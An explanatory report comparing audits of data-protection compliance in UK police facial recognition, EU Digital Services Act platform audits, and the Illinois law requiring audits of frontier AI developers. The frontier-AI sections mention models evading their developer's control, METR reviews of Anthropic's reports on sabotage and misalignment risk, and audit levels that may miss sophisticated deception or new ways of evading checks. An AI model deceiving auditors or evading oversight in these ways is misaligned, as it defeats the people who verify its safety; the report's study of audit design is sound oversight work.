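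When a system correctly identifies Black people at a higher rate than white people, Black people on a watchlist are more likely to be caught than white people on it, even if the system makes no false alerts. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people on a watchlist walk past the camera, and the system recognises 60 of the Black people and 50 of the white people. An audit that checks only false alerts would miss this difference.

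BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported that eight of the ten false alerts in the Met's figures for 2024–25 involved Black people. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance could be chance depends on who was scanned. By chance, eight or more of the ten would involve Black people about 5% of the time if half the people passing the cameras were Black, but less than once in 10,000 times if a fifth were. The software may not be the cause, because a watchlist with many Black people on it could also produce more false alerts for Black passers-by. To separate the effects of the software and the watchlist, an auditor would need the ethnic make-up of the crowd and of the watchlist, along with the false alerts.

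In November 2026 His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces, reported on police use of retrospective facial recognition. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and that they had to make further enquiries before acting on it, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. Some users had also uploaded blurred images or images with several faces.

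These findings fit the ICO's complaint that staff did not always understand their responsibilities, but they are more serious because they can lead to the arrest of an innocent person. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly. In December 2025, the Home Office had identified bias in the software used to search the Police National Database. Four months earlier, the ICO had rated retrospective use in South Wales and Gwent highly. Its summary does not specify which software the two forces used, so the later discovery does not prove the rating wrong.

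None of these audits measured whether facial recognition catches more offenders than the same officers would catch without it. The comparison also matters for data protection, because the ICO asks whether the use is necessary and proportionate. A force could test this by deploying the cameras on randomly chosen days, keeping the number of officers the same every day, and comparing arrests of wanted people on days with and without the cameras.

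### The case for consent, and its costs

Because the organisations consented, the ICO's auditors could see demonstrations and internal records and talk to staff, access that outside academics can't count on. *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO’s recent audit outcomes report*, by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, describes the recruitment findings as information that is "generally jealously guarded". A compulsory notice can also give auditors access to files, but people who fear a penalty tend to answer only what they are asked. An organisation that has asked for help may point out a problem the auditor would never have found. Because the ICO can compel an audit, even an organisation that would rather refuse has a reason to cooperate.

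Organisations that volunteer for audits may be better than average, so reassuring results from them are weak evidence about other organisations. South Wales Police had already been through a court case when it agreed to the first audit, and it probably had less to fear than a force whose policies nobody had ever challenged.

Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit* drew attention to two other concerns, that the ICO had agreed the scope with the forces beforehand and that it had not published its recommendations in detail. The evidence for the first concern is thin. The ICO bases the scope on its own analysis of the risks, the first audit covered both main uses of the technology, and nothing published suggests that either force kept a subject out. The second concern is better founded. The summary describes the full findings as "solely for the use of" the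 two forces, and outsiders cannot check in a year whether the forces have dealt with two high-priority problems that nobody has named. ICO's *IC-493226-Q1V1* (2026) records that the ICO also withheld part of a year's correspondence with the Met about facial recognition when someone requested it.

The acceptance figures don't settle the matter either. "Accepted or partially accepted" groups vendors that agreed to everything with those that agreed to only the easier changes, and a vendor can agree to change its software without doing it. An auditor who values a record of full acceptance may also be tempted to recommend only what the organisation will tolerate, though there is no evidence that the ICO has done so.

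The ICO could fix much of this and still work by consent. It could make it a condition of each audit that it will publish every recommendation with the organisation's response and, a year later, what the organisation did. Police could withhold details that would help suspects avoid the cameras. Some organisations would refuse these terms, and the ICO could use assessment notices to compel them to be audited. The Netherlands Court of Audit names the operators it examines and explains each failure, and they still answer its questions, although it too has legal powers.

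The government plans new legislation on police facial recognition and an independent watchdog, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The ICO wants the new rules to build on data protection law rather than replace it. Meanwhile, the technology is spreading. In November, the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch (2026) objected to a trial in which 100 Met officers scan faces with handheld devices. The ICO had watched a pilot of such scans during its 2025 audit in Wales, but gave the forces informal feedback instead of a rating because the pilot was so new.

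## Yearly audits of large online platforms under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire outside firms to audit them, whereas the ICO sends its own auditors. Like New York's bias audits, DSA audits are commissioned and compulsory, but they cover much more, from how a company answers complaints to the design of its recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts or videos each user sees. The companies build most of this software themselves, so the vendor and the operator are usually the same.

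### What Article 37 requires

The duty applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the European Commission has put them on its list. The list includes Facebook, TikTok, X, Wikipedia, AliExpress and Booking.com. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT as a search engine and Roblox and Reddit as platforms, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* reports that the three services have until the end of December to comply with the additional rules.

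Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires these companies to pay for an audit at least once a year. The auditor cannot have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for the next 12. The same firm can audit a company for no more than ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result. The company must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer questions. The company chooses the auditor, and the article does not bar it from replacing that auditor after a bad report.

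The auditor's conclusion on each duty is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Unless the overall opinion is "positive", the auditor recommends measures and a timetable. The company then has one month to adopt a report on how it will carry out the measures. It can refuse a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any other steps it has taken.

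### How auditors reach reasonable assurance

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires "reasonable assurance", which, as in financial auditing, means high but not absolute confidence. The regulation sets no percentage for this. The auditor needs enough reliable evidence to state whether the company complied. If the evidence falls short, the auditor must explain why.

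The firms that did the first audits followed ISAE 3000, an international standard that accountants use for checking things other than financial accounts. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, list its main techniques. An auditor could apply them as follows to the setting that lets users turn off recommendations based on profiling, which the DSA requires large platforms to offer:

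- Inquiry (mostly interviews with managers): ask the responsible manager how the setting works.
- Inspection: read the design documents and a sample of the code.
- Observation: watch an engineer change the setting.
- Re-performance: change it on a test account and check that the recommendations change.
- Confirmation: ask someone outside the company for evidence that supports its account.

The Commission's rules allow auditors to interview engineers, examine the training material that contractors use to moderate content, run tests in simulated environments and try to trick a system. Auditors must always test the company's internal controls, but they only have to test compliance itself, including how algorithms behave, if they have reasonable doubts or consider a test necessary.

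The rules also require auditors to base their criteria on the benchmarks the company already uses to monitor itself. Suppose a platform meets its target of answering 90% of complaints within 14 days. An auditor who thinks seven days would be a better target can still conclude that the platform complies, and add a comment about the benchmark. A company with a lenient target therefore has a better chance of a positive conclusion.

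### X's risk assessment and its first auditor

Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, such as the spread of illegal content. X's first audit, by FTI Consulting, shows how an auditor judges compliance with these articles. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes what followed.

FTI audited X against Article 34(2), which requires a company to consider how its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data affect each risk. FTI found basic gaps in X's assessment of all four. X told the auditors that it had assessed data-related risks separately, but did not provide the document.

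FTI also objected that X had counted its policy "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" only as a safeguard. Under this policy, X leaves more borderline posts online but limits how widely they spread. FTI expected X to also consider that leaving such posts online can create risk.

FTI reached a negative conclusion on Article 34(2) and on the duty to reduce risks. It reached no conclusion on whether X had kept the supporting documents, because it could not verify that they existed. These findings are good evidence that X's assessment was incomplete, but they do not show how much harm X's recommender caused, which would have required measuring what users saw.

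X refused to carry out the recommendations on risk. It argued that the Commission was already investigating its compliance with the same duties, that the meaning of those duties was uncertain, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. These are fair reasons to wait before redesigning a policy whose legal status is in dispute, but they do not justify failing to produce an assessment that X said it had.

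X then hired a different firm, BDO, for the audit covering 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025 (X, 2025). BDO issued no conclusion on duties the Commission was investigating. Changing auditors is not suspicious in itself, since some other EU laws require companies to do it regularly. But X had rejected the critical findings and could expect BDO to withhold judgement on those duties, because BDO belongs to an industry group that recommends doing so. Where BDO did comment, it sometimes asked for little. On out-of-court dispute settlement, for example, X (2025) states that BDO recommended no measures.

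### Results from three rounds

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds. KPMG audits some of the platforms itself.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with published audits | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |
| Positive conclusions on individual duties | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
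| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions look worse than the individual conclusions because one negative conclusion is enough to make the overall opinion negative. YouTube's first audit, published by Google (2024), covered about sixty provisions. If each provision had an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, 98% of such audits would end with a negative overall opinion. In 2025, only the pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive overall opinion, as Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* also reports.

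The fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% may overstate the improvement. The percentages seem to exclude duties on which auditors reached no conclusion, since they add up to 100 without them. BDO reached no conclusion on duties where FTI had failed X, so the share of negative conclusions fell without any change at X. The 2025 figures also include four services that had not published an audit before.

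KPMG reports that Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any service. Part of this increase may come from how KPMG counted. Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied it to every duty within that article, so one failure could count several times.

Auditors also reached different overall opinions on similar facts. Every conclusion BDO reached on X was positive or positive with comments, but it gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of Commission investigations. For the same reason, the auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion. The Commission's rules allow a negative overall opinion only when at least one conclusion is negative, so BDO's opinion does not seem to follow them.

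In 2025, platforms most often failed the duty to tell people who report illegal content what the platform has decided and how they can challenge it. On this duty, 43% of the audit reports were negative. No platform failed the duties on recommender systems, though KPMG thought companies still explained too little about how much weight each factor has. Compliance departments mostly did well too, but auditors found missing approvals, a lack of structured training on the DSA and poor evidence of who reported to whom.

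There is no full count for 2026 yet because companies had not published all their reports by 1 December (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected the argument and failed Pornhub on protecting minors for the second year running. In its new risk assessment, X acknowledges that AI makes it cheaper to fake sexual images of real people. It mostly discusses images made elsewhere, although the Commission is investigating X's own chatbot, Grok, over such images.

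### Are the audits too static?

Solarova and colleagues read the 2024 audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and compared the evidence on three duties.

| Duty | YouTube (auditor: EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how recommendations work | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Could not establish that the settings worked throughout the period |
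| Show minors no adverts based on profiling | Reported checking how YouTube separates minors from adults, without giving accuracy figures | Accepted the age that users had stated | Withheld its opinion on protecting minors, leaving age detection unexamined |
| Target no adverts using sensitive data | Found that advertisers could not select sensitive categories | Noted that contracts made others responsible for the data | Tested that the system blocked banned keywords |

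They argue that the firms' techniques suit systems that stay the same until someone changes them, such as a company's procedure for approving payments. A recommender system keeps learning from new data while engineers run experiments on it, so a setting that works on the day of the audit may not work a month later. KPMG's audit of TikTok best supports this argument. KPMG's auditors said they could not get enough evidence about all the changes to the recommender, and they reached a negative conclusion. EY's auditors reached positive conclusions without showing that they had solved the same problem. TikTok seems to have received a worse result because its auditors admitted the limits of their audit.

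The comparison covers only the public versions of the first-round reports, and the confidential parts may contain more technical detail. Its findings are a stronger criticism of the auditors' work than of the law, because the Commission's rules allow repeated tests on live systems.

As an alternative, Solarova and colleagues propose a test with automated accounts, but they have not run it. Some of the accounts would pose as users aged 14 to 17 and others as users aged 18 to 25, with the same interests, such as gaming or fitness. Each would watch videos on its topic and then use the platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days. The auditors would conclude that the platform was profiling minors unless the share of adverts matching their interests was significantly lower for the minors than for the adults.

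A platform could pass under this rule while breaking the law. Suppose 5% of adverts would be about gaming if the platform ignored users' interests, but the adult gamers see 30% and the minors who game see 20%. The platform passes because the minors' share is lower, although they see four times as many gaming adverts as they would without profiling. It would be better to compare the minors with accounts of the same age that had shown no interest in gaming. Both groups would also need to watch the same videos while the auditors count adverts, because a platform can place a gaming advert beside a gaming video without profiling anyone.

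The study also discusses a method based on risk scenarios, which Meßmer and Degeling proposed earlier. Auditors plan the work, describe how a specific harm might happen, choose measurements for it and evaluate the results. For example, they might ask whether a teenager who watches a few dieting videos starts to see content that promotes eating disorders. Solarova and colleagues did not try this method on a platform either. They object that it still relies on reading code and documents and testing the interface, which may not reveal how users and algorithms influence each other.

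They concede that automated accounts behave less naturally than people, cover only a small part of what users do, and produce results that other researchers often cannot repeat. Such accounts also cannot show whether a company trains its moderators. They therefore want these tests to supplement the firms' audits rather than replace them.

### Reading X's code without its engineers

X has voluntarily published much of its recommender's code since 2023. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the version released in September 2025, about 615,000 lines, without access to X's staff or its live settings. They started from the timeline users see and traced each decision back through the code to whatever produced it. They also checked whether the published product still used each piece of code, then sorted the components by how much an outsider can learn about them.

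| What the code reveals | Example |
|---|---|
| The rule and its settings | The main ranking process drops posts more than 48 hours old |
| The rule, but not the settings in use | How much a predicted like or reply adds to a post's score |
| Only a request to another system | Grok's labels for spam or violent posts |
| Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts, which get extra chances to appear |

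They found 13 places where code in use depends on something X has not published. The unpublished parts include the models that predict how users will react to a post. The code multiplies those predictions by 30 weights, all set to zero in the published version. X cannot be using those values, since every post would then get the same base score. An outsider can therefore see that X counts likes, replies and screenshots, but not which of them it gives the most weight.

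The code was more informative about paid accounts. In 2023 it multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark, which anyone can buy, by four for their followers and by two for other users. By 2025 these boosts were gone or in code that no longer ran. The ranking model still receives an author's checkmark status, but nobody can tell whether this raises or lowers the score without access to the model.

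Old sections of the release refer to 36 settings that are no longer defined anywhere. If the researchers had not checked which code was still in use, they could have reported these settings as information X was hiding about its current system.

They also found that Grok can label posts as politically left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses the label only for statistics, and nothing in the release is inconsistent with this. But the code can also record how many posts of each kind a particular user was shown. This feature is off by default, and outsiders cannot tell whether X has turned it on.

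X's engineers could presumably answer that question in minutes and look up the 30 weights almost as quickly. An auditor has the right to ask them under Article 37. Outside researchers can apply for non-public data under another part of the DSA, and can use the list of dead ends to specify exactly what they need. The engineers would find it harder to explain why Grok labelled a particular post as spam. Running a language model again on the same post can produce a different label, so an auditor would need the labels X stored at the time.

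The study's conclusions apply to the published code, which may differ from the code X runs. In January 2026, X released a rewritten version of its recommender, which the study does not cover.

### What the Commission relied on

When the European Commission drew up the rules, it expected audit reports to be "a valuable source of information" for regulators, though the rules describe them as only one source among several. According to KPMG, by January 2026 the Commission had sent companies 58 requests for information, which led to 15 investigations.

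The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and published preliminary findings in July 2024. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (DSA Observatory, 2025) reports that the platforms published their first audits at the end of 2024, so the audits cannot have started the case. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for the misleading design of its checkmark, for its archive of adverts and for refusing to give researchers adequate access to data. The fine did not cover the failures in risk assessment that FTI had found, which were still under investigation.

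The largest fine so far did concern risk assessment. In July 2026 the Commission fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million for failing to assess and reduce the risks from unsafe and counterfeit goods (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it had invested heavily in assessing risks. The Commission found that AliExpress had underestimated the number of illegal offers because it relied on a single measure that covered only part of its moderation (Ernicke, *Digital Services Act*).

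An auditor could have found that weakness by reading the risk assessment and asking how the company calculated the figure. But in the first round, AliExpress's auditor, KPMG, withheld its opinion on these duties because the Commission was already investigating the company's compliance with them, so the Commission had to rely on other evidence. The marketplace Temu, which the Commission fined €200 million in 2026 for similar failings, had not published any audit report by December 2025.

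The public record of these three fines does not show that an auditor's finding led to any of them. But the Commission receives the full reports, including confidential parts, so they may have helped its investigators in ways outsiders cannot see.

### The dispute over standards

The European Contact Group, an industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, defends withholding audit opinions during a Commission investigation by arguing that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. Both concerns are understandable, but an auditor can state what evidence a conclusion rests on, as FTI did in its audit of X. Withholding an opinion also removes independent scrutiny where the Commission already suspects a problem.

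The firms' complaint about vague rules is more convincing. A platform must carry out a new risk assessment before it launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on risks, but the law sets no threshold. At least three auditors in the first round told companies to write clearer policies on when an assessment is needed, but none of them decided whether a feature already launched should have had one. KPMG attributes the many comments on risk assessments to the law's broad wording and wants more guidance. X used the same uncertainty to justify rejecting FTI's recommendations.

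Guidance from the Commission can help. In July 2025 it published guidelines on protecting minors, and Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their own procedures with them. Solarova and colleagues warn that rigid standards would not suit every platform or keep up with changing algorithms. The Commission could avoid much of this by setting minimum benchmarks for the most disputed duties and letting auditors add criteria for each service. It could also decide whether auditors may withhold an opinion just because an investigation is open, which it had not formally addressed by December 2025.

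## Independent audits of frontier AI developers

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, as the EU already does with large online platforms. The law concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The companies that build these models also run them and use them in their own research, so they are usually both vendor and operator.

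### What the Illinois law requires

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide for developers by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit if a developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Only a handful of models exceeded that computing threshold in July 2026, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The law also covers developers based outside Illinois if people in the state can use their models.

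Each of these companies must publish a safety framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The model might do so by helping someone make a biological weapon, for example, or by evading its developer's control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company recognises dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model, protects it from theft and manages the risks of using it internally.

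The auditor judges whether the company has substantially complied with these duties, which include following its own framework. The audit report must explain any material deviation and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them enough power. New York City's bias audits require no comparable assessment of the company. But the Illinois law doesn't require the auditor to test a model, so an audit could consist entirely of reading documents and interviewing staff. The audit also doesn't have to cover the company's separate duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

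A bigger weakness is that the law lists the subjects a framework must cover but doesn't say how strict the framework must be. A company that promises outside tests of every new model and skips them once has broken its framework and risks a fine, while a company that promises only to consider outside tests may comply without ever commissioning any. Companies therefore have a reason to promise less. They must publish and justify any material change to the framework, though, so outsiders could notice a company weakening its promises.

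Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting experts in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could presumably qualify by working with such experts. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay must not depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the work, but the developer may require the auditor to read it on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking.

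Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and information whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency also receive a redacted copy, so officials may not learn much more than the public. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, such as skipping the audit, and up to $3 million for each later one.

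Illinois largely modelled its law on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which also make developers publish how they manage risk and report serious incidents. California allows 15 days for an incident report and New York 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois also allows 72 hours. Neither California's law nor New York's has an equivalent to the Illinois audit requirement, as Latham & Watkins points out. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the requirement as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, while trade groups warned about liability, standards and the effects on open-source work, Particle News reports.

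### How much an auditor would need to see

The law gives auditors little guidance on how much evidence is enough. Brundage and colleagues proposed an answer in January 2026. Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and his co-authors come from more than twenty other organisations, some of which assess AI models and could gain from more auditing.

Under the proposal, audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, the theft of models or data, and harm that develops between people and AI, such as emotional dependence. Illinois's law covers only catastrophic risk. The proposal would also apply to any model less than about a year behind the best, regardless of how much computing power was used to build it. A model's closeness to the best is a better guide to danger than the computing power used, though a company can more easily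 tell in advance whether it will exceed a computing limit.

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the whole company because an accurate test of one model can still mislead. A company may control its public chatbot carefully while its researchers use a riskier version. An engineer may relax a filter or connect the model to a new tool after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may still cause harm as part of an agent that takes many actions in sequence. Thieves who copy the model from a poorly protected research server can run it without the public version's safeguards.

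Auditors would therefore also examine the company's computing hardware and its governance. Records of computing power might reveal a large training run that nobody had mentioned. Interviews might reveal that managers press safety staff to approve a model early to meet a launch date, even though the written policy requires a full review.

The proposal sets out four levels of assurance. Higher levels require more access and rely less on the company's word.

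| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, key staff | Gaps between documents and practice |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Some of the internals of key systems, decision records, past incidents, staff from several departments | Problems outside their samples, hidden training runs |
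| 3. High | Several years | All models, relevant internal communications, anything else they ask for | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, facilities inspected at short notice | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

At level 1, an auditor might report that in three weeks it found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor could report that it repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. The second conclusion gives much more information about the organisation, but it still depends on the company not actively deceiving the auditor.

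Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They considered level 3 very difficult at the time and level 4 infeasible. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1, $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars a year at levels 3 and 4. A company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on a $1 million audit. The maximum Illinois fine for skipping the audit once is also $1 million, so the first fine alone is a weak deterrent.

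### METR's review of a claim by Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has published several reviews of developers' safety claims. In 2025, it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by AI. METR read the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review of it, received written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees. Brundage and colleagues, who include three METR staff members, count this review among the first level 1 audits.

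A more extensive review followed in 2026. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Faster research could produce dangerous capabilities before the company has prepared for them.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined staff surveys, staffing data, records of computing power and test results for released and unreleased models. They did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models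 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

The reviewers also read a private version of Anthropic's August report, which was less definite than the public one. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall factor might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. Because it had read both versions, METR was able to suggest that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

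METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main evidence was an index combining many benchmarks, which gave a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The result depended heavily on the method. Other reasonable choices gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

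METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outside reviewers can thus accept a company's overall conclusion and still question whether the company recognised a warning sign in time.

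Readers cannot check most of this for themselves. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer with the same data might have reached a different conclusion.

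The terms of METR's reviews in 2026 varied considerably.

| Review | What METR saw | What companies could control |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March | Their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and non-public evidence | Which non-public evidence METR disclosed |
| Anthropic's claims about misaligned models, October | The company's internal risk report only | Whether METR published at all, and any part of the text |
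| Anthropic's speed of research, November | Internal data, staff interviews and the private risk report | Which non-public information METR disclosed |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents the pilot. The companies had no editorial control over it, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The October review is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). Anthropic could have blocked that review, but it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. In November, Anthropic had less power over the text but removed most of the key evidence, so the terms alone do not predict how much readers will see.

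A veto is still worse than letting the company remove evidence, because the public may never learn that a blocked review existed. In November, METR was able to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future.

Reviewers can also be open about their own revisions. METR (2026) expected changes to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix explaining the differences. Readers of the New York or Dutch audits can rarely compare a first draft with the final text.

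### Secrecy

Frontier developers have good reasons to keep some evidence private, since details of a training method could help competitors and a description of a security weakness could help thieves. Brundage and colleagues suggest methods from other industries, such as having auditors work on company premises or giving the most sensitive documents to only a few members of the audit team. Secure computing environments could also let auditors test a model without copying it or revealing their questions to the company. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried such an arrangement, but only on small systems that were not in normal use.

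These methods keep a careless auditor from leaking secrets, but they do little to help outsiders check the auditor's work. If a company bans notes and copies, a second auditor may not be able to work out how the first reached a conclusion. The company could instead store the auditor's working papers securely on its premises, where an oversight body could inspect them.

Someone independent also needs to judge the redactions. In March 2026, METR (2026) did this for another Anthropic report on sabotage, considering how much the company had removed and whether its stated reasons were sound. Illinois requires the developer to justify its redactions but doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the justification is fair. It could require auditors to do this and to identify which conclusions depend on evidence the public cannot see, since they could do both without revealing secrets.

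A company will sometimes refuse to show the evidence even to the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to hold an unjustified refusal against the company, as financial auditors can. Otherwise, a company with something to hide could do better by refusing access than by granting it.

### Few auditors and fast-changing models

An auditor of a frontier developer needs to understand AI testing, computer security and corporate governance, and sometimes biology or weapons. Few people have this knowledge, and many who do have worked for the developers or own shares in them.

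METR's work on Anthropic's speed of research gives a rough idea of how much staff time audits need. It took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks, to cover one subject at one company. If each of the ten subjects in an Illinois framework took as long, a yearly audit would occupy about six people full-time. Some subjects would surely take much less time, but others, such as security against theft, could take more.

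Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialist firms for parts of it. The lead auditor should own no shares in the company, but other team members could if they disclosed them. A recent employee of the company could advise on a narrow technical question without leading the audit. These are reasonable compromises for a young field, but a shareholder should not be the only person on the team able to judge an important piece of evidence.

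Models can also change faster than auditors can publish. METR's November review covered models from 15 July, almost four months earlier. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine slow-moving matters, such as governance, once or twice a year, review major releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor the public system's behaviour automatically. A certificate would become invalid when an important assumption behind it no longer held. Deciding which changes are important is difficult. If every small update triggered a new review, auditors would spend their time on trivial changes, but a lenient rule could miss a small filter change that makes a system much easier to misuse.

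The results of a yearly audit of procedures stay useful for longer than those of technical tests on a single model version. Suppose a developer releases twenty versions of a model in a year, and its framework requires a safety review before each release. If an auditor finds that three versions were released without a review, that finding about the organisation is still useful when the twenty-first version appears. It doesn't establish whether any of the twenty versions was safe, so the audit supplements technical tests but cannot replace them.

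### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Illinois bans audit fees that depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who hopes to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed. The law doesn't require developers to change auditors after a set number of years, and it doesn't make auditors wait before selling them other services. EU law includes both safeguards for platform audits.

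Brundage and colleagues warn about auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients, citing Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop accounting fraud. Other industries often consider an audit firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15%, and there may not be enough developers for several such firms. The limit might therefore have to be higher for frontier AI, or audit firms could also work for other industries.

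Refusing payment from developers does not make an auditor fully independent of them. METR acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and free use of their models. It needs their cooperation for future reviews, and a company it criticises could stop cooperating. A legal right of access, as in Illinois, helps only if the developer also cannot replace an auditor that criticises it.

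Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research on alternatives to developers paying their auditors directly, with progress by the end of 2026. At level 3, the money would have to come from someone other than the audited company. Illinois's law already makes large developers share the state's costs of administering it, so legislators could extend this levy to cover audits and have the state assign the auditors. Developers would still pay, but they could no longer reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract. The state would need enough expertise to choose auditors well, and a poor choice would affect every developer assigned to that auditor.

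### Whether to license auditors

Illinois requires auditors to be competent but doesn't license them, so the developer is the first to judge whether its own auditor is competent. New York City's bias audits work similarly, and auditors there calculated the same ratio in different ways.

Governments could instead audit developers themselves, as the ICO does for data protection. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could hire enough experts or keep up with the technology, and they don't want one institution to have too much power over AI. They would leave the work to private auditors and have public authorities set minimum standards and punish negligence. They propose an accreditation programme with several grades and separate endorsements for specialities, along with an "auditor of auditors" similar to the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The new body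 could inspect audits and revoke an auditor's accreditation, while the government would approve its standards.

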